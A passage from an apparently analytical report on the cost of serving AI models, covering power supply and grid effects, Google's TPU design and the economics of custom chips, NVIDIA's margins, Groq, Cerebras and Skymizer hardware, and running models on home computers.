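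Fuel is unlikely to be the expensive part of on-site generation. In August 2026, the gas needed to generate a kilowatt-hour at typical efficiency cost about 2.2 cents at the main American trading point, according to the EIA. An operator also has to pay for turbines, maintenance, a gas supply and enough spare units to cover breakdowns. Epoch AI assumes grid power throughout its model and notes that on-site generation would probably raise the cost of the facility.

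Elon Musk's company xAI took this route at Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Ostrovsky, the company hastily installed gas turbines, which reportedly lacked pollution controls, and brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. By Epoch AI's cost figures, which are for newer chips, each day's delay at a site of that size would have cost about $3 million. xAI used Colossus 1 to train its Grok 4 model, but idle chips cost just as much when they are meant for inference.

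That speed also meant more air pollution for residents. A University of Tennessee analysis for TIME magazine found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. The unit cost of inference doesn't include the harm from this pollution unless a regulator or a court makes the operator pay for it.

### Limits that grow with size

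A single rack may be able to run on an existing commercial building's electricity supply, while a gigawatt campus can need new power lines, substations and power plants. Waiting for them is a diseconomy of scale, a disadvantage that grows with the size of the site. Ostrovsky notes that the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts, while training the most advanced models could require 10 gigawatts by 2030 if trends continue.

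Large sites can also push up the price of power for everyone. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, simulated the American wholesale market hour by hour and found that existing data centres had raised prices by 2 to 6% on average, and by much more near the biggest clusters. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, wholesale prices rose by 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Ostrovsky cites an independent market monitor that attributed up to a quarter of this increase to data centres, though some analysts blame the regional grid operator's flawed demand forecasts.

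The effect on household bills is less clear. A 2025 Lawrence Berkeley study that Ostrovsky cites found that states where demand grew tended to have lower average retail prices. If existing lines and power plants have room for a new customer, the utility can spread their cost over more sales. If the utility has to build new lines or plants, household bills rise unless the data centre pays for the construction.

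A special tariff for large users can make the campus pay for power it doesn't use. Suppose a utility billed the campus for at least 85% of its maximum consumption, when it uses 71%. Its power bill would rise by a fifth, but its total cost by only 1.4%. The tariff would protect other customers if the operator overestimated its needs. A busy data centre could easily afford it, but it would be harder on an operator whose expected demand never arrived.

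*Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, defends the industry against the charge of "hogging" the grid. It argues that data centres provide wide economic and public benefits and that policymakers should judge their energy use against the work it produces. ITIF therefore wants Congress to have federal agencies develop standard measures of energy per unit of work. Measurements by Vellaisamy and colleagues suggest a weakness in this idea. When answers in their test grew longer, energy per token fell by 90%, but total energy, which is what a local grid has to supply, rose fivefold.

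Operators could also reduce the strain by using less power at the busiest times. Ostrovsky reports that the American grid could free up 76 gigawatts of capacity if data centres partly shut down during peaks, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. For Epoch AI's campus, the lost computing time would cost about $20 million a year. If a utility agreed to connect the site one day sooner in return, the earlier start would cover the first year's loss. Ostrovsky cautions that the technical problems are significant, and that data centres would already do this if it were easy.

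Inference can get round the limits on a single site more simply, by using several sites, because each rack can answer requests without the others. Ten sites of 100 megawatts could run the same racks as one gigawatt campus. By the earlier estimate, Google would have needed 325 racks running Kimi K2.6 to produce its entire output in May 2026, and that equipment would draw only about 50 megawatts. Larger models, longer prompts and uneven demand could multiply that figure several times, but a company could still spread the load over sites far smaller than a gigawatt.

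## Google's TPU: a chip that pays only at large volume

Hardware costs a data centre much more than electricity, and a very large operator can cut its hardware cost by designing its own chip instead of buying GPUs. The design costs hundreds of millions of dollars no matter how many chips the operator makes. Google has run inference on its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), since 2015.

### What the chip leaves out

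An ordinary processor has many circuits that predict the next instruction, fetch data early and reorder work. They speed up unpredictable programs, but a neural network repeats the same few operations in a known order, so the first TPU omitted these circuits. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that control circuits took up just 2% of the chip, compared with 30% for calculating units and 37% for data memory.

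Most of the calculating happens in a 256-by-256 grid of 65,536 multiply-add units. The chip first loads one weight into each unit. Input numbers then enter from the left and move across the grid. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight, adds the result to a running sum and passes the sum to the next unit. The chip therefore reads each input once and uses it 256 times, which saves energy because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than arithmetic.

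The units are small because they work with 8-bit whole numbers. An 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point multiplication. NVIDIA's K80, a GPU of the same period, had 2,496 multiply-add units for 32-bit numbers on a larger chip. The TPU also had 28 megabytes of on-chip memory, compared with 8 on the K80, so it could keep intermediate results close to the grid. The weights still had to come from slower memory outside the chip.

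### Three minutes of voice search

Google's engineers had discussed special chips since 2006, but concluded that the few programs that would benefit could run almost free on spare capacity in the company's data centres. They changed their minds in 2013, when a projection showed that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition would force Google to double its data centres. The engineers designed, built and deployed the TPU within 15 months, aiming for ten times the performance of a GPU at the same cost.

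Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with the K80 and an Intel server processor from Google's data centres, using six programs that represented 95% of the TPU's work.

| One chip | Intel Haswell | NVIDIA K80 | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion operations a second | 1.3 | 2.8 | 92 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Power when busy, watts | 145 | 98 | 40 |
| Average speed on Google's programs (Haswell = 1) | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

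The TPU was about 15 times as fast as the K80 on average, ranging from no faster on one program to 60 times as fast on another. Whole TPU servers did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as K80 servers. Google would not publish what it paid for chips, so the paper uses watts as a stand-in for cost, and outsiders cannot tell whether Google met its tenfold target.

Part of the TPU's speed advantage over the K80 GPU came from a time limit. Google's most heavily used program had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the K80 had to run batches of 16, at 37% of its maximum output, while the TPU could run batches of 200, at 80%. The TPU was therefore 17 times as fast under the limit, but would have been only about 8 times as fast if both chips had run at maximum output.

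The comparison also favoured the TPU because the Intel processor ran all six programs with 32-bit numbers. Jouppi and colleagues estimate that using 8-bit numbers instead would have cut the TPU's advantage in work per watt, not counting the host server, from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. GPUs were catching up. By the time the paper came out, NVIDIA was selling the P40, which could perform 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the TPU's peak, though it used far more power.

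The TPU's main weakness was slow memory, which put its balance point at a batch of about 1,350 requests. With batches of 200, Google's most popular program used only 13% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. The K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's performance, but the engineers had no time to design the circuits for it.

### A chip for training and a chip for inference

In April 2026 Google announced its eighth generation of TPUs, the first with separate chips for training (the 8t) and inference (the 8i). The table combines the first TPU's figures with those in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). The last row applies the balance-point formula for a dense model, with 8-bit weights on the first TPU and 4-bit weights on the new chips.

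| | First TPU | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion operations a second | 92 | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 8 | 216 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 34 | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| On-chip memory, megabytes | 28 | 128 | 384 |
| Most chips in one directly linked group | – | 9,600 | 1,152 |
| Balance point, requests | 1,350 | 483 | 294 |

Google's inference chip, the TPU 8i, has a fifth less calculating speed than its training chip but a third more memory bandwidth. This suits decode, which depends more on bandwidth than on calculating speed, and lowers the number of simultaneous requests needed to fill the chip from 483 to 294, about the same as the H100 GPU's 295. A mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3 would need 32 times as many. Other companies make inference chips that need fewer simultaneous requests.

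Google also changed how the chips connect. Each 8t chip links to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and a message in a group of 1,024 chips may have to cross 16 links. The 8i has more long-distance links, which cut the maximum to seven. Training mostly sends data between neighbours, but a mixture-of-experts model may send a token's data to any chip in the group, so the longest route matters more for such a model.

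The on-chip memory probably holds less of a model's working data than Google suggests. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that it keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip". At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, 384 megabytes holds the KV cache for about 5,500 tokens, roughly one average DeepSeek conversation per chip. A chip serving hundreds of users would have to keep nearly all of their caches in main memory.

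Google says the 8i delivers up to 80% more performance per dollar than its predecessor, Ironwood, and up to twice the performance per watt. Both figures measure technical progress from one TPU to the next, so they are not evidence that a specialised chip beats a GPU of the same year. Google published no such comparison alongside the announcement.

Two more versions, the 8i Max and the 8tx, are due in 2027. Dotson (2026), in *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*, reports that the 8i Max is meant for very long prompts and has twice the 8i's calculating speed and memory, while the 8tx protects confidential data during inference. The 8i Max combines two TPU chips, according to Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips* (2026), and the 8tx has the same architecture as the 8t. Google can presumably reuse much of the design work, which makes it cheaper to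 serve a narrow market.

### Dividing up the design cost

Google has not disclosed what a TPU costs to design, but estimates exist for similar chips. Industry experts told Reuters that one version of a chip like OpenAI's could cost as much as $500 million, and that the software and hardware around it could double that, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI's secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape*. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates that designing a fairly large chip for the newest, "2-nanometre" manufacturing process costs $725 million, including $314 million for software and $154 million for checking the design, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*.

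These outside estimates may be high. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* notes that earlier IBS figures, up to $590 million for a 3-nanometre chip and $217 million for a 7-nanometre one, were maximums. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) also gives $725 million, citing supply-chain sources, but this is probably the same estimate because the figures match exactly.

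| Chips made | Design cost per chip at $500 million | At $725 million | At $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $72,500 | $100,000 |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $7,250 | $10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | $725 | $1,000 |

The $2-an-hour machine from the unit-cost example produces tokens at 56 cents per million when full. Adding $50,000 to its price would raise that to 95 cents, adding $5,000 would raise it to 60 cents, and adding $500 would raise it by less than half a cent.

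Some of the cost recurs with every new design, because each one needs its own set of masks, which the factory uses like stencils to make the chip's layers. SemiAnalysis' *The dark side of the semiconductor* puts the cost of a set at more than $10 million for a 7-nanometre chip and nearly $40 million for a 3-nanometre one. Spread over 10,000 chips, the masks alone would add as much as $4,000 to the cost of each chip.

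The number of chips an operator needs to recover its investment is:

Break-even volume = design cost ÷ saving per chip

If an in-house chip cost $1 billion to develop and each one saved $10,000 compared with buying a GPU, the operator would have to make 100,000 of them to break even. They would fill about 1,400 racks of 72, which would need around 200 megawatts if they drew as much power as GB200 racks. A single well-filled rack is enough to run a large model efficiently, so the minimum efficient scale of designing the chip is more than a thousand times that of using it. The operator also has to reach that volume before a better chip replaces the design. Google easily operates at this scale, having built a network that can link more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one installation.

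### NVIDIA's profit

An in-house chip may do more work per watt or per dollar of manufacturing, which is a real economy in Bain's terms. It also lets the operator avoid paying a supplier's profit, which is a pecuniary economy.

The second saving can be very large. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56 cents of profit after tax for every dollar of sales. The split before tax is more useful here:

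| Each dollar of NVIDIA's revenue | Cents |
|---|---|
| Making the products | 25 |
| Research, sales and administration | 8 |
| Operating profit | 67 |

At those margins, $23,400 of a $35,000 GPU and server would be operating profit. An operator that avoided all of it would cut the example machine's hourly cost from $2.00 to $1.33, and its cost per million tokens from 56 cents to 37. These savings are an upper limit, because other companies supply part of the server, and an operator that hires a partner to help develop its chip has to pay the partner's profit. NVIDIA's suppliers also make a profit, which the 25 cents already includes, and an operator that designs its own chip would usually have to pay that as well.

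The possible gain from better engineering is smaller. A chip that did the same work at half the manufacturing cost would save about 13 of the 100 cents. A chip that did twice as much work per watt would halve the power and the building needed for each token. Together these make up 19–25% of the cost in the earlier breakdown of a gigawatt site, so the saving would be around a tenth. This efficiency is worth more to an operator that cannot get a larger grid connection, because the same site could then produce twice as many tokens.

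By designing their own chips, the biggest buyers could avoid paying NVIDIA a profit far larger than the cost of a design. The large cloud and internet companies that NVIDIA calls "hyperscale" customers accounted for $60.1 billion of its revenue for the quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If NVIDIA earned its average margin on those sales, its operating profit from them was about $40 billion, enough to pay for 80 designs at $500 million each.

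If NVIDIA halved its prices, its operating profit on hardware that now sells for a dollar would fall from 67 cents to about 17, and an operator with its own chip would save only those 17 cents. Because NVIDIA has room to cut prices, an in-house chip can be useful as a threat. 3DTested's *OpenAI and Broadcom to finalize custom AI processor in the coming months* reports that OpenAI sees its chip partly as a way to bargain with suppliers, especially NVIDIA. Small buyers cannot make this threat, but they would benefit if NVIDIA cut prices for everyone.

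### Other large operators

Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips. Amazon, like Google, has had separate lines for training (Trainium) and inference (Inferentia), as Glitchwire's *Google splits TPU strategy with eighth gen chips* (2026) points out. Google has gone furthest in replacing GPUs. Ars Technica's *Google unveils two new TPUs designed for the "agentic era"* (2026) says most of Google's cloud AI infrastructure uses TPUs, while most companies committed to building AI models buy all the NVIDIA chips they can get.

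OpenAI, a newcomer to designing its own chips, announced plans in October 2025 with Broadcom, a chip company, for 10 gigawatts of them. According to Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*, OpenAI designs the chip for its inference work, and Broadcom handles manufacturing, networking and assembly into systems. The first racks were due in late 2026 and the last by 2029. If each chip drew as much power as one in a GB200 rack, 10 gigawatts would run about 4.8 million chips. Even three successive designs at $1 billion each would then add only about $600 per chip. If OpenAI stopped after the first small production run, the design cost per chip would be many times higher.

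A company can also spread the cost by selling its chips to others. For years customers could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. Google now also installs them in customers' own data centres and has nearly 100 TPU customers, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027, but the companies have not disclosed prices or quantities (EconoTimes, *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027*, 2026). Sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google's cloud division in the third quarter, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026).

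These sales give smaller operators more access to specialised chips. A start-up that rents a few TPUs benefits from their efficiency without paying to design a chip, but its rent includes a profit for Google instead of NVIDIA. The chip's designer gets the savings from scale, and how much it passes on to customers depends on competition between Google and NVIDIA. Even Meta, which has its own chip, now uses TPUs to serve AI models to its users.

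### Late chips and changing models

Software has been an obstacle to selling TPUs. Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a free toolkit that Meta created, but the popular inference programs vLLM and SGLang could run on TPUs only through JAX, Google's own toolkit. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported in October 2026, 11 years after Google began using the chip, that new versions of both work directly with PyTorch, mostly without rewriting. Google could manage without direct PyTorch support for so long because it wrote its own models and could adapt them to the hardware. An operator that runs other people's models has to keep adapting its software as new ones appear, and has fewer chips to spread the cost over.

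A new chip may also arrive late or not work. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI finalizing custom AI chip design ahead of 2026 launch* warned that the first version OpenAI sent for manufacture might not be fully functional. Delay is expensive because rival chips improve fast. Suppose a new GPU delivers 80% more performance per dollar than the last one, which is the gain Google gives for the TPU 8i. Suppose also that an operator's own chip arrives a generation late and is only as efficient as the old GPU. Avoiding NVIDIA's profit might cut the operator's cost by a third, but each token would still cost about 20% more than on the new GPU.

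Designers also have to guess what models will look like years ahead. In July 2016, 90% of the TPU's work came from two older types of neural network, and none of Google's six test programs had more than 100 million weights. The following year, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Some of the original TPU's designers had also expected batches large enough to reach the chip's peak speed, but the developers of Google's services wanted fast answers and kept their batches small.

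Google reduces this risk by designing chips and models together. Vahdat writes that Google sized the 8i's on-chip memory for the KV caches of reasoning models and chose the new link pattern to suit how those models communicate between chips. These choices could lose their value if a new kind of model had much smaller caches or needed fewer exchanges between chips. DeepSeek also uses its GPUs for training at night, which would be harder with a chip suited only to inference, although Google says both of its new chips can do either job.

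NVIDIA faces the same design costs and risks, but it can spread them over the largest volume in the industry. Its revenue doubled in a year while its operating expenses rose by 57%, so those expenses fell from 10% of revenue to 8%. An operator that spends $1 billion designing a chip would have to use it in place of $12.5 billion worth of GPUs to match that 8%. GPUs have also adopted much of what once set the TPU apart, including fast 8-bit arithmetic, circuits that multiply whole blocks of a matrix and fast links between dozens of chips. Operators therefore gain less from specialisation, and the case for an in-house chip depends more on how high NVIDIA can keep its profit margin.

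## Groq, Cerebras and Skymizer: chips that need fewer users

Google's inference chip needs about as many simultaneous requests as a GPU to run at its lowest cost, but Groq and Cerebras, two American companies, build chips that can in theory run at full speed for one or two users. Skymizer, a Taiwanese company, has announced a chip for organisations that want to run a large model on their own premises. Small operators gain less from these designs than they might expect from the low user counts, because a large model needs many Groq or Cerebras chips, and Skymizer's chip is too slow for its cost per token to fall very far.

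### Two ratios

Yuan and Long compare chips by two ratios. The first divides calculating speed by memory bandwidth, which gives the number of operations a chip can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte and requires two operations per user, so each byte gives the chip four operations to do for each user:

Users needed to fill the chip = (calculating speed ÷ memory bandwidth) ÷ 4

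With 4-bit weights instead of 8-bit ones, the H100's balance point for a dense model drops from 295 to 148.

The second ratio is calculating speed divided by memory capacity. A buyer needs enough memory to hold the model, and this ratio determines how much calculating speed comes with that memory, whether or not the buyer has enough work to use it.

| Chip | Memory, gigabytes | Operations per byte read | Users needed to fill it | Trillion operations a second per gigabyte |
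|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 | 591 | 148 | 12.4 |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 | 626 | 157 | 12.0 |
| Groq's first chip | 0.23 | 9 | 2 | 817 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 | 6 | 1 | 2,841 |
| Skymizer HTX-301, eight-chip card | 512 | 36 | 9 | 0.06 |

Both Cerebras ratios are about eight times too high. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) point out in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that the company's advertised speed of 125,000 trillion operations a second assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight calculations. Without that assumption, the speed is 15,600 trillion and the ratios are 0.74 and 355. Yuan and Long made the equivalent correction for NVIDIA's chips but not for Cerebras's. Even with the correction, the Cerebras chip has almost 30 times as much calculating speed per gigabyte of memory as an H100.

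### Fast memory in small amounts

A GPU keeps a model's weights in memory chips beside the processor. Groq and Cerebras keep them in SRAM, memory built into the processor itself, which is much faster but takes up far more silicon per gigabyte. Groq's first chip has only 230 megabytes, so even a small model must be spread over many chips. Groq's software plans every calculation and transfer in advance, so the chips lose little time coordinating. Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips. Memory takes up half the chip's area, and the chip can read it about 6,000 times as fast as an H100 GPU reads its separate memory chips.

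DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 400 gigabytes at four bits per weight. Yuan and Long calculate that holding it would take about 1,700 Groq chips or nine Cerebras wafers. Nine wafers have 396 gigabytes of memory, so an operator would need at least ten to have any room for KV caches.

Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for one Cerebras system cost $450,000. The wafer accounts for only about $20,000 of this, but it raises the total because it needs custom power delivery, cooling and wiring around its defects. Ten systems would therefore cost $4.5 million before Cerebras's profit. A later article, *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026), puts the speed of these systems at about 2,000 tokens a second per user on the most advanced models. At that speed, over a life of 35,000 hours, the parts alone for ten systems serving one request at a time would cost $18 per million tokens.

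Serving more requests lowers this cost. The links between wafers are slow, so Cerebras gives each wafer a different set of the model's layers and passes only small intermediate results from one wafer to the next. With a single request, nine of the ten wafers are always idle. Ten requests can keep all ten busy, which cuts the cost to about $1.80. Several requests could also share each wafer if their caches fitted.

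At 2,000 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes half a second. If each person sends one request a minute, keeping one request in progress all the time would take 120 people, and keeping ten in progress would take 1,200. That is a twentieth of the number who could fill a GPU rack running Kimi K2.6, but each token would cost about 18 times as much as on the rack.

Long conversations raise the minimum further. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, with its full context of a million tokens would take about 20 CS-4s, Cerebras's newest systems. Serving 256 such requests at once would take about 40 and cost more than $20 million. The CS-4 is twice as fast as its predecessor but has the same 44 gigabytes of SRAM per wafer. Newer manufacturing processes barely shrink SRAM, so models are likely to need more wafers as they grow.

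Xie and colleagues estimate that 24 of the older Cerebras systems cost as much as five GB300 GPU racks, which have nearly 100 times as much memory in total. They also sampled 432,000 requests from coding agents and found that almost half were longer than 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted in May 2026.

Cerebras's main customer is therefore one of the largest AI companies, OpenAI, which has committed to buying 750 megawatts of inference capacity and accounts for nearly all of Cerebras's $24.6 billion order backlog.

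### Groq chips in an NVIDIA rack

In December 2025 NVIDIA paid Groq $20 billion to license its technology and hire most of its staff. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) judge in the SemiAnalysis article *Nvidia* that Groq's chips are uneconomical on their own for serving many users, because the weights leave little memory for KV caches. But they think customers will pay a large premium for the speed.

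NVIDIA now sells the design as the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips with 500 megabytes of SRAM each, and announced in August 2026 that it was in full production. Each chip can perform about eight operations per byte read, much like Groq's first chip. The rack has 128 gigabytes of SRAM, so holding DeepSeek-R1 would take four racks.

NVIDIA designed the LPX to work alongside a rack of 72 of its newest GPUs, called Vera Rubin. In one arrangement NVIDIA describes, the GPUs process the prompts, store the KV caches and compute attention, while the Groq chips run the experts. The two racks exchange data throughout the generation of each token. In another arrangement, the Groq chips run the small drafting model for speculative decoding. Both arrangements need a GPU rack as well as a Groq rack, so the smallest installation is larger than with GPUs alone.

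Buying two kinds of machine also commits an operator to a ratio between them for years. Xie and colleagues note that models that reason at length increased the amount of decoding, and that coding agents then reduced prefill work by reusing stored prompts. An operator with only GPUs could have moved them between prefill and decoding as the workload changed.

Independent measurements of the LPX so far cover only speed. NVIDIA reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a dense model with 31 billion weights, with prompts of 100,000 tokens. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* says this was a private, pre-release system, whereas the competing results came from live public services, which other customers' requests can slow down.

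The result also suggests that a few users would not use the rack's full capacity. If all 256 chips were working on one request, generating 3,431 tokens a second would use only about 0.07% of their computing capacity, not counting attention. Reading the weights would take less than 1% of the time. Most of the remaining time is probably spent passing data between chips and waiting for earlier steps to finish, which Yuan and Long's ratios do not include.

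NVIDIA projects up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt with the LPX as with a GB200 rack, for a hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights at 400 tokens a second per user. It also projects up to ten times the revenue per megawatt, but attributes up to five times to the new GPUs alone, so the Groq chips would roughly double revenue. The projections assume that some customers pay $45 per million tokens and others pay $150. Anthropic charged the higher price for fast mode at launch, but has since lowered it.

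### What customers pay for speed

Prices for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, give a better idea of what speed is worth, because many companies offer it on different hardware. At four bits per weight, it would fit on two Cerebras wafers. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (Low) API 服务商基准测试与分析* ("provider benchmarks and analysis") compares 14 providers, using prompts of 10,000 tokens:

| Provider | Tokens per second |
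|---|---|
| Cerebras | 1,779 |
| SambaNova | 742 |
| Groq | 470 |
| Microsoft Azure | 407 |
| CoreWeave | 93 |

CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, was the cheapest at 4 cents per million tokens, for a mix of mostly input tokens. The most expensive provider charged about 36 cents, so Cerebras's customers paid at most 8.9 times CoreWeave's price for 19 times the speed.

Artificial Analysis' *Groq* lists the same model at 20 cents, about five times CoreWeave's price, for about five times the speed. But with the model set to reason for longer, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives an average of 3.7 minutes per test task on Groq, 3.8 on Azure, which was presumably using GPUs, and 0.9 on Cerebras. Groq's service was probably still using its first chip, since the second never went on sale and the company was still waiting for the third in August.

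These prices may not reflect costs. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* puts the cost of running the model on NVIDIA's B200 at 1.1 cents per million tokens, at 50 tokens a second per user. That figure is for a different mix of tokens than the prices, but even CoreWeave may be charging well above its cost. Cerebras could be making a profit or selling below cost to win customers.

### Slow memory and a low entry price

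Skymizer's HTX-301 uses ordinary computer memory and a cheap, older 28-nanometre manufacturing process. Each chip reads its memory at 102 gigabytes a second, about 3% of the H100's speed. Yuan and Long calculate that a $28,000 server with 16 of these chips could hold DeepSeek-R1 and serve two users at 20.3 tokens a second each, for about $12 per million tokens. A $19,000 card with eight chips would serve one user at about 16 tokens a second, for $20 per million tokens.

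With one user, the machine reads 18.5 gigabytes for each token. A second user makes tokens cheaper because the two share 8 of those gigabytes. The rest is the model's experts, which two users rarely share, so each token still requires reading about 14.5 gigabytes. Yuan and Long would serve more people by adding identical servers, which leaves the cost at $12 however many servers the operator buys.

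On these figures, the minimum efficient scale is a single server with two users, but only because the memory is too slow for a large batch. With 128 requests at once, the server would have to read nearly the whole model at every step, which would take about 0.7 seconds at the reading speed Skymizer's rating implies. The cost would fall to roughly $2.60 per million tokens, but each user would get only one or two tokens a second.

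The chip also leaves most of its computing capacity idle, as a GPU does at low load. Two users would use about 5% of it. The table's figure of nine users is for dense models. For DeepSeek's design, the figure is 32 times higher, or nearly 300. Idle capacity matters less here because the chips are cheap.

Yuan and Long compare the $12 with their estimates for GPUs, but the evidence behind the three figures differs:

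| System | Cost per million output tokens | Source of the speed | Source of the hardware price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skymizer server, 2 users | $12 | Rated, not measured | Estimated from parts |
| Eight H100s, 16 users | $21 | One developer's benchmark | Assumed, $350,000 |
| 96 H100s, thousands of users | $0.26 | Tests by LMSYS | Assumed, $350,000 per eight GPUs |

The rated speed is plausible, since it requires only 36% of the memory's full bandwidth. The price is less convincing. Yuan and Long put each four-chip card at $7,000, so the $28,000 total covers four cards but not the server that holds them. Adding $5,000 for the server would raise the cost to about $14 per million tokens.

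Processing prompts would add more. Even at full calculating speed, the 16 chips would need about ten seconds to read a prompt of 8,000 tokens. Skymizer recommends using GPUs for prefill, but the $12 does not include the GPUs.

The product was still changing in 2026. In a press release that April, Skymizer (2026) previewed a card with six chips and 384 gigabytes of memory and offered early access, but gave no price or measured speed. Yuan and Long, who had help from the company's executives, describe cards with four and eight chips and DDR5 memory. TechRadar's *Tiny company steals AMD's thunder and challenges Nvidia* reports that the memory is the older DDR4.

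A GPU node that reached half its rated memory speed would cost just under $4 per million tokens, less than the Skymizer server. Yuan and Long call the Skymizer server's saving per token modest and emphasise its purchase price, which is about a twelfth of the node's. But the $10,000 server that Zhao and colleagues described in 2025 was even cheaper to buy and nearly as fast for one user. It would cost more today, because 400 gigabytes of memory alone would cost $8,000 at the $20 a gigabyte that Yuan and Long assume.

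Skymizer's chip may be easier to obtain than a GPU because it needs neither the fast memory nor the advanced packaging that limit GPU production. Groq's current chip avoids the same shortages. Patel and colleagues consider this a reason for NVIDIA to sell it, since NVIDIA can make more Groq chips without making fewer GPUs.

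## A personal computer against a cloud service

Anyone who wants to run a large model for their own use can buy an ordinary computer instead of a special chip. Several desktops and laptops now have enough memory for models with more than 100 billion weights. They run these models fast enough for conversation, but each token usually costs much more than it would from a paid service.

### The same model at home and from a service

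OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b takes up about 64 gigabytes. The table shows the cost of running it on three machines for four years, excluding electricity. The first cost column is for someone who needs 72,000 output tokens a day, or 72 answers of 1,000 tokens.

| Machine | Price | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens, at 72,000 a day | Cost per million tokens, running all day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
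| NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small desktop | $4,699 | 41 | $45 | $0.91 |
| Apple laptop with M5 Max chip, 128 GB | $7,000 | 88 | $67 | $0.63 |
| NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card | $16,000 | 221 | $152 | $0.57 |

The Spark's speed comes from *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080*. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) gives the other two speeds, and a Reddit user measured the one for the laptop. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio* gives a price of $7,000 to $10,000 for the laptop, and the table uses the lowest price. The workstation card also has to be installed in a computer.

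These speeds are possible because gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. In HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review*, a dense 70-billion-weight model ran at only six or seven tokens a second on similar home machines, even with its weights compressed to three bits.

CoreWeave charges 4 cents per million tokens for gpt-oss-120b. That price is for a mix of mostly input tokens, so a fair comparison has to count the laptop's input tokens too. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, the laptop processes 2,710 input tokens a second and generates 76 output tokens a second. If three-quarters of all tokens are input, it takes about an hour to handle a million tokens. Running all day, the laptop would cost about 20 cents per million tokens, five times CoreWeave's price but less than the 36 cents that the most expensive provider charges. For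 the person who needs 72,000 output tokens a day, it would cost about $17 per million tokens, more than 400 times CoreWeave's price.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, a larger open model, allows a comparison of output tokens alone. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* reports about 35 tokens a second on a Mac Studio desktop with Apple's older M3 Ultra chip. It suggests that the new M5 Ultra could exceed 120, assuming a fourfold rise in speed. That is probably too optimistic, because Apple (2026) claims a fourfold gain in calculating speed but only 50% more memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode. A 50% gain would give about 52 tokens a second.

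An M5 Ultra with 256 gigabytes costs about $9,500 or more, according to prices collected in *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026). Running nonstop at 52 tokens a second, it would cost $1.45 per million output tokens. At 72,000 tokens a day, it would cost $90 per million. Even the lower figure is above DeepSeek's peak price of $1.32 for the same model, and it is eight times Doubleword's price of 18 cents.

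### Idle hours and missing batches

A simpler example separates the causes of this gap. Suppose a computer costs $4,000, lasts four years and writes 20 tokens a second, a realistic speed for a dense model of moderate size. Hardware Corner lists a 27-billion-weight model that takes up 26 gigabytes on the M5 Max laptop, which reads memory at 614 gigabytes a second. Dividing 614 by 26 gives 23.6 tokens a second, the same speed as in the test with the shortest prompts.

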